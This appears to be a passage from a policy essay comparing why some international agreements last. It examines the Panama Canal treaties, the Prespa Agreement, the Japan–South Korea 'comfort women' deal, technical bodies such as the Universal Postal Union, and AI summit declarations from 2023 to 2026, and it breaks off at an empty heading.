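A 1903 treaty gave the United States permanent control of the Panama Canal and a ten-mile-wide strip of Panama around it. After deadly riots there in 1964, several U.S. presidents tried to negotiate a replacement. President Carter and Panama's ruler, General Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977. The Panama Canal Treaty ended the 1903 arrangement and promised to hand the canal to Panama by the end of 1999. The Neutrality Treaty gave the United States a permanent right to defend the canal's neutrality.

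Panamanians approved the treaties by about two to one in a plebiscite that October, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Panama Canal Treaty*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties* cites a September 1977 poll in which 23 per cent of Americans were in favour and 50 per cent against, and an Associated Press poll put the figures at 29 and 50.

In Gallup's polls, support for the Panama Canal treaties rose from 36 per cent in the autumn of 1977 to 45 per cent in January 1978, while opposition fell from 46 to 42 per cent. The White House took this as a sign that its campaign was working. But Ted Smith and Michael Hogan re-examined the polls in a 1987 article in Public Opinion Quarterly and concluded that opinion had barely changed, and that the apparent shift came largely from differences in the questions.

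Support for the treaties depended on how poll questions were worded. When CBS News and The New York Times asked about the treaties in October 1977, 29 per cent approved. The interviewers then asked people to suppose that the United States could always send troops to keep the canal open, and 63 per cent said they would approve. The Senate later wrote a right of this kind into the Neutrality Treaty, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that a majority still opposed the treaties the following spring. As with the Iran deal, people were more willing to accept terms that an interviewer described than the agreement they had heard about.

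The opposition was well organised. Reagan had revived his failing 1976 presidential campaign by promising to keep the canal. Conservative groups sent "truth squads" around the country, and the American Conservative Union broadcast half-hour programmes against the treaties to more than nine million viewers. Former president Gerald Ford, Henry Kissinger, some union leaders, and companies worried about their investments in Latin America supported the treaties. The actor John Wayne, a friend of Torrijos, publicly corrected Reagan's account of them.

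Two Senate leaders, the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Howard Baker, did the most to get the treaties approved. According to NWA Online, they recruited 76 senators to co-sponsor amendments on defending the canal and on priority for American ships in a crisis. The Senate approved the Neutrality Treaty on 16 March 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed, and the Panama Canal Treaty by the same margin a month later. Edward Zorinsky of Nebraska had told Carter that he would vote yes if the administration could persuade Nebraskans, but it could not, and he voted no.

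Rejecting the Panama Canal treaties would also have been dangerous, unlike rejecting SALT II. In *Giving Away the Canal*, Carter recalls an army commander's estimate that defending the canal in a hostile country would take at least 100,000 armed men. Torrijos later said he had ordered an attack on the canal if the Senate voted no.

### What the vote cost senators

Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, told the Senate that ratification of the Panama Canal treaties "will not be popular", according to the National Archives' *Advice and Consent*. He lost his seat in 1980 by fewer than 5,000 votes. In *Former NYT reporter claims fight over Panama Canal remade American politics*, the journalist Adam Clymer argues that the canal decided five such races in 1978 and 1980, and that those defeats gave Reagan a Republican Senate. He told Carolina Journal that the campaign against one of the losers, Robert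 Morgan of North Carolina, was almost entirely about the treaties.

Carter gives a higher count in *Savvy navigator of turbulent canal*, where he recalls that twenty senators who had voted for the treaties were up for re-election in 1978 and only seven returned. Some of the other thirteen had retired, however, including James Pearson of Kansas.

Clymer's claim is plausible for the closest races, but almost any issue could have decided those. In 1980 inflation was high, Iran was holding American hostages, and Reagan won by a landslide. In *A Man, A Plan …*, a review of Clymer's book in the Washington Examiner, the conservative writer Craig Shirley agrees that the treaties hurt their supporters but adds that the races often depended on much else. A better test would compare these senators with colleagues from similar states who voted no. Dale Bumpers of Arkansas voted yes and was re-elected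 in 1986, even though his opponent was still attacking him for that vote.

Opponents of the Panama Canal treaties probably did political damage to individual senators who supported them, though the extent is hard to measure. The opponents never got the canal back.

### Why Reagan did not take back the canal

By the time Reagan became president in January 1981, the treaties had been in force for more than a year. The House of Representatives had nearly blocked the money to carry them out, but on 1 October 1979 the United States abolished the Canal Zone and Panama took over jurisdiction of the territory. Reagan kept to the schedule for the rest of the transfer. To stop it, he would have had to break the treaty and then hold the canal against Panama.

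President George H. W. Bush had an even better opportunity to stop the handover of the Panama Canal. American troops invaded Panama in December 1989 and overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega, so the United States briefly controlled the whole country. The handover continued anyway. A Panamanian became the canal's administrator in 1990, and Panama received full control of the canal on 31 December 1999.

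The treaties had become very hard to reverse because the United States had carried them out. This can be called irreversible implementation, in which a government takes steps that its successors cannot undo simply by leaving the agreement. The Panama Canal Treaty expired on the day of the handover, so there is nothing left to withdraw from. Under international law, ending a treaty does not cancel rights that a country has already acquired through it. If a president left the Neutrality Treaty, the United States would lose its right under that treaty to defend the canal, and Panama would still own the canal.

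President Trump nevertheless told Congress in March 2025 that his administration "will be reclaiming the Panama Canal". Semana's *Donald Trump lanza advertencia a China sobre el control del Canal* (2026) recalls that he also alluded that year to using the army. In July 2026 he called the handover "stupid", according to ANI's *Trump: US Won't Let China Take Over Panama Canal* (2026), but his complaint was now mainly about China. Newsroom Panama's *As for Chinese Influence Over the Panama Canal, Trump insists he Eliminated* (2026) reports that on 4 December he claimed to have ended adversaries' control of the canal. Panama still owns and runs it, and because the transfer is complete, a president can't reverse it with a signature, though an army still could.

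### The Prespa Agreement

When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, its southernmost republic became independent as the Republic of Macedonia. Greece, which has a region of the same name, saw the name as a claim on its history and possibly its territory. It blocked the country's invitation to join NATO in 2008 and hindered its efforts to join the European Union.

The foreign ministers of Greece and Macedonia signed a settlement beside Lake Prespa on 17 June 2018. Macedonia would amend its constitution to call itself North Macedonia at home and abroad. Greece would accept the name "Macedonian" for its neighbour's language and stop blocking the country's entry to NATO and its progress towards the EU.

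Greek opinion was hostile to any compromise before the talks began. Protothema's *New poll* (2018) put opposition at 68 per cent on the day of the signing. Protothema's *Pulse survey* (2019) found that 62 per cent thought the agreement bad and 27 per cent thought it good. Protothema's *Majority of Greeks oppose Prespa Agreement, latest poll shows* (2019) reported that 73 per cent disagreed with it. Different companies ran these polls, so they do not show a trend. Huge crowds protested in Athens and Thessaloniki.

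In North Macedonia, the agreement's supporters tied it to EU and NATO membership in the referendum of September 2018, which asked whether people favoured membership "by accepting" the agreement, according to Sitel's *8 години од Преспанскиот договор* (2026). More than 90 per cent of those who voted said yes, but opponents had urged a boycott and turnout was about 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent the law required. The government then turned to parliament, where 81 of the 120 members approved the constitutional changes in January 2019, one more than the required two thirds.

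Greece's parliament ratified the agreement two weeks later with 153 votes out of 300. The junior party in the governing coalition had just left over the agreement, but a few of its members voted for it anyway. According to a commentary published by LSE, an election was months away and members of small parties had reason to look for another party.

### Why the opponents kept the new name

Mitsotakis, leader of the main Greek opposition party, New Democracy, condemned the vote. Protothema's *Greece will not waive EU accession veto right for FYROM* (2019) reports that he also refused to give up Greece's veto over FYROM's EU membership. According to in.gr (2019), he was already moving that January from opposing the agreement to demanding that the other side observe it properly. He became prime minister in July and kept the agreement.

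By then, leaving the agreement would have harmed Greece's position. North Macedonia had already changed its name, the concession Greek governments had sought for decades. A Greek withdrawal would have given it a good excuse to call itself Macedonia again, the name most of the world had used before. It would also have angered the United States and Germany, which had pressed for a settlement. Mitsotakis could satisfy some of his party's critics with less harm to Greece, and his government left three related cooperation memoranda unratified for years.

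Mickoski's party, VMRO-DPMNE, had boycotted the vote in North Macedonia's parliament. When it won the 2024 election, its alliance took 58 of the 120 seats, far short of the two thirds needed to change the constitution back. The same two-thirds rule had nearly stopped the agreement in the first place. Parties representing the country's ethnic Albanians, who strongly favour NATO and the EU, would not have supplied the missing votes.

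NATO membership helps to explain why North Macedonia accepted its new name. The country joined in March 2020, and supporters name this as the agreement's main benefit. Iskra (2026) acknowledges this in *Осум години Преспански договор, спорен компромис и оспорен национален идентитет*, but criticises what the country gave up in return. Membership is less useful for explaining why the country still keeps the name, because NATO has no procedure for expelling a member. EU membership is still on offer and Greece can veto it, so a government that wants to join has to keep to the agreement.

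That reward is becoming a weaker incentive. France held up accession talks in 2019, and Bulgaria then blocked them over a separate dispute about history and identity. In June 2026 Mickoski complained that the agreement's promises remained unfulfilled (Iskra, *Мицкоски*, 2026). North Macedonia's president, Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, called the country simply "Macedonia" when she took office in 2024, and the Greek ambassador walked out. In November 2026 a European Commission report criticised the government's attitude to the agreement and warned about relations with Greece (iefimerida, *Αιχμές της Κομισιόν για τη στάση της κυβέρνησης της Βόρειας Μακεδονίας*, 2026). North Macedonia remains the legal name, though some of the country's leaders avoid saying it.

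### The agreement on the "comfort women"

"Comfort women" is a euphemism for the women, many of them Korean, whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Roh's *Surprise Agreement on Comfort Women Issue and the Blowback in South Korea* describes how Japan's foreign minister suddenly announced a trip to Seoul on 25 December 2015 and, three days later, declared a "final and irreversible" settlement with his South Korean counterpart.

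Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, apologised, and Japan promised 1 billion yen, about $8.3 million, for a South Korean foundation to support the survivors. South Korea agreed to treat the matter as closed if Japan kept its promise. It also agreed to try to resolve Japan's objection to a memorial to the victims, a statue of a girl outside the Japanese embassy in Seoul. The ministers read out statements but signed no treaty, and South Korea's National Assembly did not vote on the agreement.

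The first polls were much closer than those on the canal or on Prespa. HeraldK's *Koreans mixed on ‘comfort woman’ deal* reports that 50.7 per cent disapproved and 43.2 per cent approved. More people opposed moving the statue, with 66 per cent against and 19 per cent in favour (HeraldK's *Majority of Koreans against relocating ‘comfort woman’ statue*). President Park Geun-hye's office asked the public and the survivors for understanding (Firstpost's *South Korean president pleads for understanding, support in comfort women deal*), but her government had reached the agreement without consulting many of the survivors.

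Their objections gave the opposition a moral authority that few lobbies have. Survivors and their supporters had demonstrated outside the embassy every Wednesday since 1992, and they wanted Japan to accept legal responsibility. In *South Korea-Japan Comfort Women Agreement*, Benjamin Lee (2016) found that opposition was still growing more than eight months after the announcement. Kim and Sohn recount that activists put up another statue outside the Japanese consulate in Busan in December 2016. South Korea's government had promised restraint but did not control the activists, and Japan protested that the statue violated the spirit of the agreement.

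The survivors were divided. About three quarters of the 47 who were alive when the agreement was announced accepted money from the foundation. *That thorny 'comfort women' deal*, a column in Korea JoongAng Daily, condemned the lack of consultation but warned that it might be misleading to say many survivors opposed the agreement. It put public support for renegotiation at 85 per cent, up from 60. Neither figure shows what the survivors would have agreed to if officials had asked them first, since a person can accept a payment late in life without endorsing the settlement.

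### How South Korea emptied the agreement

Parliament impeached Park in December 2016 over a corruption scandal, and Moon, who had promised to renegotiate the agreement, won the election that followed. In December 2017 an official review found that Park's government had not listened enough to the survivors and had kept some of the terms secret. The Korea Post reports that Moon's government called the agreement "seriously flawed" and decided not to use Japan's money. But in January 2018 the government said that the agreement was official and that it would not ask Japan to renegotiate.

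Moon's government then closed the foundation. It could do so without Japan's consent because the foundation was a South Korean body that needed a ministry's permission to operate. The government announced the closure in November 2018, withdrew the permission and completed the dissolution in 2019, with roughly half the money unspent. Japan objected that this broke the agreement, and South Korea replied, in effect, that it had not cancelled the agreement.

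The outcome falls somewhere between a reversal and quiet non-observance. South Korea openly shut down the main institution the agreement had created and stopped treating the issue as closed, but it never withdrew from the agreement. This let Moon respond to the survivors without being blamed for formally ending a deal with Japan. In 2019 South Korea's Constitutional Court described the agreement as political and without legal force, which further reduced the need to cancel it.

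His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted closer relations with Japan. Yoon's government said it respected the agreement as official, but it did not rebuild the foundation. President Lee Jae Myung said in August 2025 that Koreans found the agreement hard to accept but that overturning a promise between states was undesirable.

Lee has been firmer about the underlying dispute. In June 2026 he told reporters that he wanted a sincere Japanese apology before the two armed forces agreed to share supplies (Park Chan-kyong, *‘Attacker would need to say sorry’*, 2026). He has said that historical issues "have not been fundamentally settled" (Global Times, *South Korean president says sincere apology from Japan for colonial rule*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with a "final and irreversible" settlement. In August he promised to restore the survivors' honour (The Korea Times, *Lee vows to restore honor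 of women sexually enslaved by imperial Japan*, 2026). Civic groups still accuse him of putting diplomacy with Japan ahead of historical justice (Metro Seoul, *시민단체 李정부 1년 비판...“셔틀외교 뒤로 밀린 역사정의*, 2026).

### Why two agreements lasted and one did not

| | Panama Canal treaties | Prespa Agreement | South Korea–Japan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early poll | 23% for, 50% against (US) | 68% against (Greece) | 43% for, 51% against (South Korea) |
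| Vote in the legislature | 68 of 100 US senators, twice | 81 of 120 in North Macedonia, 153 of 300 in Greece | None |
| Critics who took office | Reagan, 1981 | Mitsotakis, 2019; Mickoski, 2024 | Moon, 2017 |
| Position in 2026 | Carried out in full | Legal name in use, some leaders avoid it | Formally in place, foundation gone |

Of the three agreements, South Korea's had the best initial poll but fared worst. Initial unpopularity was therefore a poor guide to which would last, although South Korean opinion later hardened against the agreement.

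Irreversible steps seem to have mattered most, but who took them and what remained to be done also mattered. The United States gave up territory, and North Macedonia rewrote its constitution. In the South Korean case, Japan took the steps that were hard to reverse. Abe had apologised and Japan had paid the money by the summer of 2016, which left Japan with nothing to withhold. The settlement was called "irreversible", but it depended on every later South Korean government continuing to regard the issue as settled.

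This cannot be the whole explanation for Panama, because the canal stayed in American hands for two decades after the Senate's vote. During that time, the risk of a hostile Panama was much of the reason the United States kept the agreement. Outside rewards also gave North Macedonia a reason to keep its agreement, but politicians will stop believing in such rewards if they never arrive. South Korea had no comparable reward for keeping its promise. Better relations with Japan were valuable, and the United States wanted them, but nobody had made a specific benefit depend on the foundation's survival.

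The case for a legislative vote is weaker, since the Senate's approval did not protect the 1992 climate convention. The votes in these cases seem to have helped by leading to a constitutional change in North Macedonia and a law that paid for the canal transfer. A vote in Seoul might have helped mainly by requiring lawmakers to hear the survivors first. Park's party had a majority until April 2016 and might have approved the agreement anyway.

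Those directly affected opposed the other agreements too. Many American residents of the Canal Zone fought the treaties, and Greeks in the region of Macedonia were among the angriest opponents of Prespa. They had votes and allies, but no one thought the canal or a country's name was theirs alone to give away. The South Korean survivors were in a different position because the agreement was supposed to settle a wrong done to them, and a government can hardly accept an apology on someone else's behalf.

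Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered. The South Korean agreement lacked a vote, a lasting reward and an irreversible step by South Korea, and the people with the strongest claim to be heard had not agreed to it. Any one of these could explain the outcome. Chance could also explain it, since Park fell over a scandal unrelated to Japan, and a conservative successor might have kept the foundation open until it had spent its money. The cases are also famous and their outcomes are known, which makes it easy to find a pattern in them. An agreement that won a parliamentary vote but required no irreversible step, or one that required such a step but won no vote, would be a better test than another case like these.

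## Agreements made by experts that few people have heard of

Most international agreements never face the hostility that the Panama Canal treaties did, because few people know they exist. Specialists have written thousands of them, on subjects such as airmail labels, radio frequencies and the lights a ship must show at night. Governments rarely withdraw from them. According to Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that only 90 of the 534 international organisations in their data had lost a member through withdrawal by 2022.

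### Why technical agreements last

One reason is that people use these agreements every day without noticing them. A letter from Peru reaches Norway because both countries' postal services follow the same rules, and customers would complain within days if the mail stopped.

Leaving would therefore hurt quickly, and often hurt the country that left more than the others. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's pilot licences and aircraft safety certificates if these meet minimum standards, which members set through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. If a country left, every other country could refuse its aircraft and crews. Thailand faced a milder form of this in 2015, while still a member. ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how it supervised its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding new flights.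 Thailand set up a new aviation regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

Technical agreements also have defenders inside government. The officials who handle postal rates or radio frequencies often do so for years, know their foreign counterparts personally, and brief the minister if anyone proposes leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, suspect that such officials limited the American withdrawals of January 2026. This is a guess, since nobody outside the government knows what the officials argued. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful were among the 66 bodies that President Trump decided to leave.

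Finally, politicians gain little by attacking an agreement that they would first have to explain. Scholars once assumed a "permissive consensus", in which voters would tolerate whatever cooperation their governments arranged. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, argue that this tolerance ends when people become aware of an issue and divided over it, and a politician mobilises the discontent. To change policy, the discontented also need an opportunity, such as an election or a referendum. An obscure agreement, such as one on airmail labels, can last a century without meeting any of these conditions.

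### The Universal Postal Union

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), founded in 1874, sets the rules under which more than 190 members deliver each other's mail. The United States, a founding member, joined by executive agreement under authority that Congress had already given to the president and the postmaster general.

When a seller in China posts a small package to Ohio, the US Postal Service delivers it and charges China's post office a fee called terminal dues. Under a system dating from 1969, developing countries paid lower fees than rich ones, which benefited China. Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, put the cost to the Postal Service at about $500 million a year, according to *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020). In August 2018 Trump issued a memorandum objecting to the fees, which he said favoured foreign sellers over American ones and put private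 couriers at a disadvantage.

Talks at a congress of the Universal Postal Union failed, and in October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal. The administration immediately said it would cancel the notice if it got better terms. Talking Points Memo called the withdrawal "an obscure move that hasn't garnered much attention".

People who depended on international mail did pay attention as the deadline approached. An election official in Thurston County, Washington, warned that overseas ballots relied on an agreement "that most of us have never heard of". The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that officials had to send out ballots by 21 September 2019, before anyone would know whether the United States was staying in the UPU, and that returning one by private courier could cost a voter $30 to $70. Time reported that exporters feared losing faster customs clearance just before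 the holidays. Even the coding systems on international mail labels belonged to the UPU, according to Mailing Systems Technology's *Questions Remain on International Mail Following USPS Presentation on UPU Withdrawal*. The Postal Service warned business customers that it might not be able to honour their contract rates after 30 September (Supply Chain Dive).

The UPU's director general, Bishar Hussein, described a "nightmare scenario" in which packages piled up undelivered. Navarro promised "absolutely no disruption" to military, election or holiday mail. The Guadalajara Reporter printed both predictions, but neither was tested.

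When members met again in Geneva in September 2019, the United States wanted every country to be free to set its own delivery rates immediately. The congress rejected this by 78 votes to 57 and unanimously adopted a compromise the next day. According to NALC, the American letter carriers' union, the United States, China and a group of European countries had worked it out. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could start setting their own rates from July 2020, if they met certain other requirements, and the rest would change more slowly. A Chinese postal official expected his country's payments to almost triple, but thought the overall effect would be small because China would also collect more. The United States withdrew its notice of exit in a letter dated 10 October, a week before it would have taken effect (UPU's *US officially revokes intent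 to withdraw from postal union* (2019)).

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) kept the United States as a member by giving up part of the pricing system that had caused their dispute. By one count that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite, governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave an organisation. But Trump's notices to leave UNESCO and a treaty on medium-range missiles in the same period led to no new terms. The postal dispute was easier to settle because the United States wanted a specific change, other members could make it without giving up too much, and both sides would have had trouble delivering mail without a deal.

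### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly flew low over each other's ships, bumped hulls and pretended to attack. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to an American aircraft carrier several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how such encounters led to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Naval staff negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet Navy signed it at the Moscow summit that also produced SALT I, which got far more attention.

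Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of each other, and neither side may simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over the other's ships. It does not limit how many ships or weapons either country has. The navies exchange complaints through naval attachés posted to each other's capitals and meet every year to discuss them. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, by the historian David Winkler, Winkler considers the attachés and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability.

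Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, according to Pedrozo. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious clash. Relations between the two governments were fairly good in the early 1970s, so the agreement was probably not the only cause.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (IncSea) faced a harder test in the spring of 1980. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, the Senate had shelved SALT II, and the US Navy complained of eight violations in one month around one of its ships in the Barents Sea. The Navy's most senior officer considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon lawyer objected, arguing that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and that the review was the proper place to complain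 about harassment. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Its hosts were hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said of the agreement, "It's worked very well." He said that the Soviet Navy had stopped some kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. The Soviet Navy also had its own reason to keep the agreement. Pedrozo notes that it gave the navy a direct relationship with the US Navy, something the Soviet army lacked with its American counterpart, and so raised the Soviet Navy's standing at home.

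The agreement did not end confrontations at sea. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in coastal waters the agreement did not cover. Bogart, in another review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, says the book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including some with the Chinese navy. McKinney also criticises the book for using almost no Russian sources, so the favourable record is largely American.

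Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because Chinese fishing boats and law-enforcement vessels did most of the harassing. Naval officers can keep a promise about the warships they command, but an agreement between the two navies would not have bound the crews of those other vessels.

The American and Russian navies met in Moscow in May 2021 to review their Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement (U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021)). It is unclear whether they have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). Hostility may make it harder to sign a new agreement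 of this kind than to keep an old one. Denmark turned down a Russian proposal for a new agreement in October 2026, Vedomosti reported.

### The migration compact

Few people had heard of the Global Compact for Migration during most of its negotiation, but it was notorious by the time governments adopted it. It is a political commitment with 23 aims, such as collecting better data and fighting people-smuggling, and it affirms each state's right to set its own migration policy. The United States left the talks in December 2017. Every other UN member accepted the final text in July 2018, although Hungary pulled out within days.

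That September, far-right activists in Austria and elsewhere began attacking the compact in online videos and petitions, claiming it would create a human right to migrate. Austria had represented most EU countries in the talks, but its government, a coalition that included the far-right Freedom Party, announced on 31 October that it would not join. Poland, the Czech Republic, Australia and Israel were among the countries that followed in November. In Belgium, the largest party in the governing coalition quit the government over the compact, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. When the UN General Assembly voted on 19 December, 152 countries endorsed the compact, five voted against and twelve abstained.

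The case fits the account by De Vries and colleagues well. Campaigners made people aware of the compact, and parties that opposed immigration joined the campaign against it. The compact was not binding, so a government could drop it by announcing that it would. Several of these governments already disliked immigration in July, when they accepted the same text, so that dislike alone does not explain the reversal.

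Hardly anyone had a practical reason to defend the compact. No traveller's visa or company's business depended on it, so a government that left lost some goodwill abroad but nothing its voters would notice.

### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) was never as obscure as the UPU, but American voters did not divide by party over it until the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. In a Pew survey that spring, about six in ten Democrats and three in ten Republicans thought the organisation had handled the outbreak well.

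President Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in 2021 before it took effect. De Vries and colleagues suggest that Trump's plan to leave could be seen as an attempt to distract voters from his government's response to the pandemic. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The United States stopped its funding and recalled its staff during the one-year notice period, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It left on 22 January 2026.

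In the official announcement, *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization*, Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy (2026) blamed the WHO for mishandling the pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members. They presented the exit as a promise that Trump had kept. The voters they were addressing had by then formed an opinion of the organisation, which few had done in 2019.

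Leaving the WHO was also easier to defend than leaving the UPU would have been. Much of the WHO's work is spotting outbreaks early and helping countries contain them, so the harm from leaving may take years to appear and be hard to trace. The administration said it would work directly with other countries instead (AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026)). Voters faced no deadline that would force them to find out whether this worked as well, as the ballot deadline had in the postal dispute.

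### Whether obscurity protects an agreement

An agreement may be both obscure and durable because it requires little of anyone. Undemanding agreements start few arguments, so they attract little attention, and governments have little reason to leave them. A link between obscurity and durability therefore does not show that obscurity protects agreements, which researchers call a selection problem.

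Comparing military agreements between Russia and the West is a rough way to separate the two. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings are easier to negotiate than arms control because they require only minimal changes in how armed forces operate. The public knew little about any of the agreements in this table, but some required much more than others.

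| Agreement | Main demand on members | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Follow safety rules, meet every year | Reviews continued until at least 2021 |
| Missile launch notification, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Both sides still gave notice in 2024 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1990 | Limit tanks and other weapons, accept inspections | Russia suspended it in 2007 and later withdrew |
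| Open Skies, 1992 | Accept surveillance flights over the whole country | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |

The less demanding agreements lasted longer, which suggests that obscurity alone did not determine whether an agreement survived. In November 2024 Russia still used the notification channel to warn the United States before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. But this is a small set of agreements, and wider data suggest otherwise. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between how much authority an organisation has over its members and how often they leave. Their finding does not settle whether demanding agreements fail sooner, because a powerful organisation may ask little that its members would not do anyway.

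The migration compact is the best evidence that agreements are safer when few people have heard of them. Its text stayed the same between July and December 2018, but public attention grew and some governments that had accepted it changed their minds. The postal fees are weaker evidence. They favoured developing countries for almost fifty years before an American president threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union over them, but the sums were probably modest until people began buying cheap goods online.

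Attention can also help an agreement by alerting supporters as well as opponents. De Vries and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is sometimes strengthened by public conflict over it. The postal dispute was a small example. The threat of withdrawal led election officials and exporters to defend an organisation they had seldom had to think about.

Countries do leave obscure bodies. The first American withdrawal in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data was from a council on marine science, in 1919. The two researchers think the Trump administration chose small agencies in 2026 partly to show voters that it was acting against waste. Obscure bodies suit that purpose because few people will object when a president leaves them. The January 2026 list included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group but not the Universal Postal Union, the International Civil Aviation Organization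 or the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Most voters know as little about those three as about the lead and zinc group, but leaving them would have disrupted mail, flights and communications.

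## What has happened to AI commitments made at summits since 2023

Governments adopted at least one declaration on AI at each of the four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and companies also made promises at some of them. All of these are political commitments, so a government can drop a declaration without withdrawing from a treaty. Doing so would not disrupt flights or mail.

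Reversals of AI commitments are harder to spot than the earlier cases, where a president usually announced an exit. An AI commitment can lapse without anyone deciding to break it, and some are so vague that outsiders can't tell whether anyone kept them.

### What governments signed

| Declaration | Governments | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
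| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries | No | Yes | No |

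Britain held the first summit, on "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose models), at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. They promised to act "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ, which left each government free to decide what to do.

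On the second day a smaller group met without China to discuss testing. It included ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), they agreed that new models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The governments planned to share results where safe, and to develop shared standards "in due course".

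At the Seoul summit six months later, leaders affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). Their ministers set a more specific goal. They would try to agree on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, for instance because it could evade human oversight or help someone acquire biological weapons. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

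The French summit, in February 2025, had a different emphasis. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt only briefly with catastrophic risks. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign. Britain also declined to sign, but its objections were that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. These refusals were not reversals, since neither government had agreed to the statement.

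The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration a year later. It was explicitly voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. Companies separately promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it committed its signatories to very little.

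### The revoked order and the renamed institutes

The most open repudiation was of an American policy rather than a summit promise. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This gave some legal force to the kind of testing leaders were about to discuss. Like US entry into the Paris Agreement, the order had needed only a president's signature. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the same day he ordered the second US withdrawal from that agreement.

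The institutes governments set up around the time of the Bletchley summit have survived under other names. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own that week. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship.

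Both institutes continued to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Both also survived a change of governing party, in Britain in July 2024 and in America in January 2025. The new governments may have preferred renaming the institutes to abolishing them because it let them announce a new direction and keep technical staff who would be hard to replace.

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was still active in November 2026, when governments gave it a role in making test results comparable. There is little public evidence of whether its work has changed any government's decisions.

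### What was kept and what lapsed

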